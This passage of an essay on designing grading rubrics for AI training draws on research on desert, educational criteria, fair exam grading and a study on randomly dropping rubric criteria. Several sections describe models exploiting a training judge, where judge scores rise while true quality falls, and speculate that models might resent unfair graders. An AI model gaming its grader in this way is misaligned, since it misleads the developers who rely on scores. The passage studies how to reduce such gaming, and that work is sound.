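Following people's sense of what is deserved might also be a good way to influence behaviour. The law professor Paul Robinson argues that the law should follow the public's shared view of what offenders deserve, which he calls "empirical desert", because people obey and help a legal system they consider just. If Robinson is right, even a designer who cares only about incentives has a reason to give people what others think they deserve.

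Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010), in *The Disutility of Injustice*, tested part of this claim in an online survey of 59 people. Participants first rated, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with eight statements about trusting, helping and obeying the law. They then read seven real cases in which the outcome was far harsher or more lenient than most people would choose. In one, a man got eight years in prison for importing seafood in plastic instead of cardboard. Finally, they rated the same statements again as if they lived under a legal system that had decided all seven cases.

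| What the person would do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to pay a forgotten restaurant bill | 7.15 | 5.71 |
| Take a gun found in an alley to the police | 6.66 | 5.56 |
| Report someone who took an arrowhead from a historical site | 5.93 | 5.14 |
| Assume that a prisoner serving life did something terrible | 6.46 | 5.14 |

Agreement fell on all eight statements, though one of the drops could be chance. People who answer the same question twice may guess what the researchers expect, so in a second study each of the 207 participants answered only once. Those who read the unjust cases were again less willing to trust and help the law than those who read ordinary ones. Both studies recorded only what people said they would do under an imaginary legal system.

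Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013), in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, replied with seven studies. They first asked whether people share a view of desert that the law could follow. Their 530 participants largely agreed on which crimes deserved more punishment, with an agreement score of about 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, but disagreed widely on how much. About 95% of answers ranged from no punishment to four years in prison for taking two pies from an all-you-can-eat buffet, and from two weeks to the death penalty for a baby's death in a car.

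They then looked for an effect on obedience. Dissatisfaction with the law correlated only weakly with willingness to break it (0.10 in one group and 0.22 in another). Two further studies, with 236 and 289 people, compared reasonable sentences with absurd ones, such as 20 years for stealing a T-shirt in the second study. Willingness to obey or cooperate with the law did not differ significantly in either study.

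A study of 193 law students did find an effect, but it didn't last. Some students read stories about unjust laws or an unjust failure to prosecute. The table shows the students' average willingness to commit minor offences, with higher numbers meaning greater willingness. Some students answered immediately and others after a delay.

| Stories | Asked immediately | Asked 7 to 10 days later |
|---|---|---|
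| None | 35.2 | 35.5 |
| Unjustly harsh | 38.8 | 36.6 |
| Unjustly lenient | 37.9 | 35.2 |

This is good evidence that reading about injustice once has little lasting effect on what people say they would do. It is weaker evidence against Robinson's full claim, which concerns people who live with unjust laws for years. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein acknowledge this limitation. They think sentences should mainly aim to prevent crime, as long as they don't depart so far from what offenders deserve that they provoke serious public anger.

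People seem to agree much more about how to rank punishments than about how severe each one should be, and the same may be true of scoring answers. A developer could therefore ask raters which of two answers deserves the higher score and check that the rubric puts them in the same order. The size of the gap between the scores is a question about incentives, and raters' views about what each answer deserves are unlikely to settle it.

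### Whether models or raters would react the same way

Robinson's explanation depends on respect for the law, and ordinary training doesn't require a model to respect its grader. But models learn from human writing, some of it by people who resent unfair bosses and teachers, so they might imitate that resentment. The OpenAI experiments with invented documents changed what models believed the grader rewarded, not whether they believed it was fair. Researchers could adapt the method by giving two copies of a model the same scores, telling one that its grader is fair and the other that its grader is arbitrary, and comparing how they behave afterwards.

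The claim applies more naturally to human raters, who may ignore a rule they find unjust. A rater who has to give zero to several pages of honest work may find a reason to give two points. The raters in Sadi and colleagues' study also departed from their instructions, though not necessarily because they found them unjust. Raters may also apply a rule they dislike hundreds of times a week, which is closer to the repeated injustice Robinson has in mind than reading a few stories is.

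Raters may accept a strict zero more readily if the instructions explain that points for unfinished work can teach a model not to finish. Nobody seems to have tested this with raters, but another study by Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein suggests they might. It asked the same 530 people to sentence four repeat offenders, and told half of them that each offender would enter a treatment programme that reduces reoffending. That half gave sentences 26% to 43% shorter than the other half did.

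### Knowing the criteria in advance

So far, desert has meant giving an answer the score it merits. Fairness also depends on the procedure. For example, students should know the criteria before they start work, because it seems unjust to take marks off for missing a requirement that nobody mentioned.

Critics in education worry about how students use explicit grading criteria. Harry Torrance argued in 2007 that such criteria, combined with heavy coaching, can lead to "criteria compliance", in which students satisfy the criteria instead of learning the subject. *Transparency Isn't Spoon-Feeding* (Balloo, Evans and colleagues, 2018) links this risk to teachers who read drafts and offer repeated practice until students take little responsibility for their own work. Also in 2007, Royce Sadler objected that criteria break assignments into "pea-sized bits to be swallowed one at a time". He also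 complained of "the accumulation of little 'credits' like grains of sand", which would fairly describe many additive rubrics.

Published criteria can still help students. According to research reviews cited in *From "Seeing Through" to "Seeing With"*, students like rubrics and find them useful, and rubrics may improve learning. The paper also describes a study in which some students used a rubric as a recipe while others used it to understand what good work is like. This difference may explain how rubrics can help some students learn and encourage others to tick boxes.

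Balloo and colleagues add that vague criteria are a problem for equality, because students have to guess or ask what the criteria mean, and those whose parents went to university are more likely to know what to ask. They recommend that students discuss examples of good work and restate the criteria in their own words, so that they learn to judge their own work instead of just following a list.

Most of these arguments don't apply to a model in training. It has thousands of attempts to learn what earns points, and nobody wrongs it by hiding the grading criteria. The publication test for olympiad rubrics is still useful for finding exploitable criteria. When a prompt states the rule, such as the penalty for a wrong answer, the purpose is to teach the model to follow different rules in different situations.

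The equality argument does apply to developers who compete on a benchmark. If its authors explain the criteria only to companies they know well, those companies get the same advantage as students who know whom to ask. The authors could publish the general criteria, the penalties and some retired questions with their full rubrics, and keep the current questions and rubrics secret from everybody so that developers can't train on them.

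### Equal marks for equal work

Another demand is that equally good work should get equal marks, which can conflict with attempts to prevent cheating. Online exams often give each student a random selection of questions. This makes copying harder but gives some students easier exams.

Chen, Hartline and Zoeter (2023), in *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams*, studied how to correct for this. They distinguish fairness before the draw, when every student has the same chance of an easy exam, from fairness after it, when some students have in fact been luckier than others. Marking by the share of right answers is fair only in the first sense. Their model gives each student an ability a and each question a difficulty d, so that

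chance of a right answer = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵈ)

Suppose half of the questions in a large bank are easy (d = −1) and half are hard (d = 1). A student with an ability of 0 has a 73% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 27% chance on a hard one. The table shows this student's expected score on different selections of questions.

| Questions | Expected mark |
|---|---|
| The whole bank | 50% |
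| 7 easy and 3 hard | 59% |
| 3 easy and 7 hard | 41% |

Two equally able students could therefore expect marks 18 points apart. The researchers' method uses the whole class's answers to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. If students who do well on other questions often get one wrong, that question is probably hard. The method then predicts how each student would have done on the questions they weren't given, and the final mark is an estimate of their score on the whole question bank.

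They tested the method with data from a real exam in which 35 students answered the same 22 questions. They estimated the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties from these answers, then simulated exams in which each student got ten random questions. With ordinary marking, the unluckiest student's expected mark differed by about 13 percentage points from what they would get on the full set, compared with 1.6 points with the new method. An earlier study by Max Fowler and colleagues had called such exams "reasonably fair" because the average deviation was about 5 points, but the deviation for the unluckiest student can be much larger than the average.

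The improvement is much smaller for a single exam, because students sit it once and most of the error comes from which questions they happen to get right on the day. When the simulation includes this luck, the typical error falls only from about 14.2 to 13.7 points. The method also makes marks slightly more variable and is harder to explain to students, which matters if they want to check their own marks. On the real answers, it did better than ordinary marking once each student had about seven questions.

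An AI benchmark can give every model in a round the same questions, because models tested separately can't copy from each other. The danger is that the questions will end up in later training data, so each round can use a new selection. Comparing models from different rounds would then require correcting for differences in difficulty. Large school exams often do this by including some of the same questions in two versions of the exam.

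### Dropping criteria at random

Drawing criteria at random can also make a rubric harder to exploit in training. In large collections of rubrics, many criteria, such as "well organised", are nearly the same for every prompt. A model that starts each answer with a neat bulleted summary can earn this point thousands of times, whatever the rest of the answer says. *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) tests ignoring a random share of the criteria at each training step, while always keeping at least three. The model therefore can't rely on any one criterion to earn points every time.

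All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same selection of criteria. Suppose two identical answers each meet only the first five of ten criteria. If one were scored on the first five and the other on the last five, they would get 1 and 0, and the update would encourage one and discourage the other for no reason. With a shared selection, they always get the same score. Equal treatment is necessary for learning, even though the answers aren't owed it.

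Selecting criteria at random makes some answers' advantages less steady without changing which answers have an advantage on average. Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 0.5 on a single criterion with a weight of 5, and another beats it by 0.5 on each of five criteria with a weight of 1. With the full rubric, both are 2.5 points ahead. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both are 1.25 points ahead on average, but the standard deviation is 1.25 for the first answer and only 0.56 for the second. The greater variation may slow the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion, though the researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

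They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regularly graded the model's answers to separate test questions, always on the full rubric. Without dropout, the medical score from the stronger judge peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table shows the stronger judge's highest scores and its average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

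| Criteria ignored | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best medical score, but it slowed the decline afterwards. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, and still fell 16.4 points when half of the criteria were ignored. A developer who stopped training at the peak would get much of the same benefit without dropout, but would need the stronger judge to find the peak.

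Ignoring 60% of the criteria gave a late medical score of 27.7, slightly lower than using them all, perhaps because too few were left to cover what makes an answer good. Another method, which gives extra weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers, scored even lower, at 27.0.

Most of these results come from a single training run, but the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, twice on the medical rubrics with half of the criteria ignored. Its late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 when no criteria were ignored. The two runs differ by more than any of the reported medical gains, so those gains could be due to chance. The larger model's gains of six to seven points in science are more convincing.

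Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If two criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, both are ignored only a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore grouped similar criteria and ignored whole groups. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size. But the largest gain is for the smaller medical model, where the other pair of runs shows a loss of 1.1 points.

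A criterion that prevents serious harm should not be part of the random selection. If grading sometimes omits the check for whether an answer tells a heart attack patient to call an ambulance, answers without that advice will sometimes go unpenalized. The researchers mention exempting such criteria as an extension they haven't tried.

### Which standard to use for which decision

Desert, incentives and equal treatment are each useful for different decisions about a rubric.

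| Decision | Standard |
|---|---|
| Which criteria to consider | What raters think a good answer deserves |
| Which of those to keep | What the people using the answer need |
| Weights, partial credit and penalties in training | Which behaviour scores best |
| Whether to draw criteria at random in training | Which behaviour scores best, with the same draw for every answer to a prompt |
| Questions, judge and scoring in a published comparison | Equal treatment of developers and accurate information for buyers |
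| Rules for checking and paying raters | Fairness to the raters |

A rater who wants to give the invoice program points for its decent start can first explain what that start is good for. An unfinished program has some value to a user who is a programmer and could finish it, and the rubric should probably include that value, but it has none to an office manager who can't write code. Either way, the number of points given in training should depend on how much they help the model learn to finish programs, not on how good the start is.

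If the developer also publishes the score to compare its model with others, it should decide how much credit unfinished programs get before testing any model, and then apply the same rule to every model. It should also report the share of working programs separately, so that the office manager can ignore the rest.

A rater may still object to a rule after hearing the reason for it, without being able to name any harm it would cause. The developer can then keep the rule, record the objection and look at similar answers after some training. If the model now writes more answers of the kind the rater objected to, comparing them may show what was wrong. Testing the rubric on edited answers, as with the medical checklists, may reveal the problem sooner.
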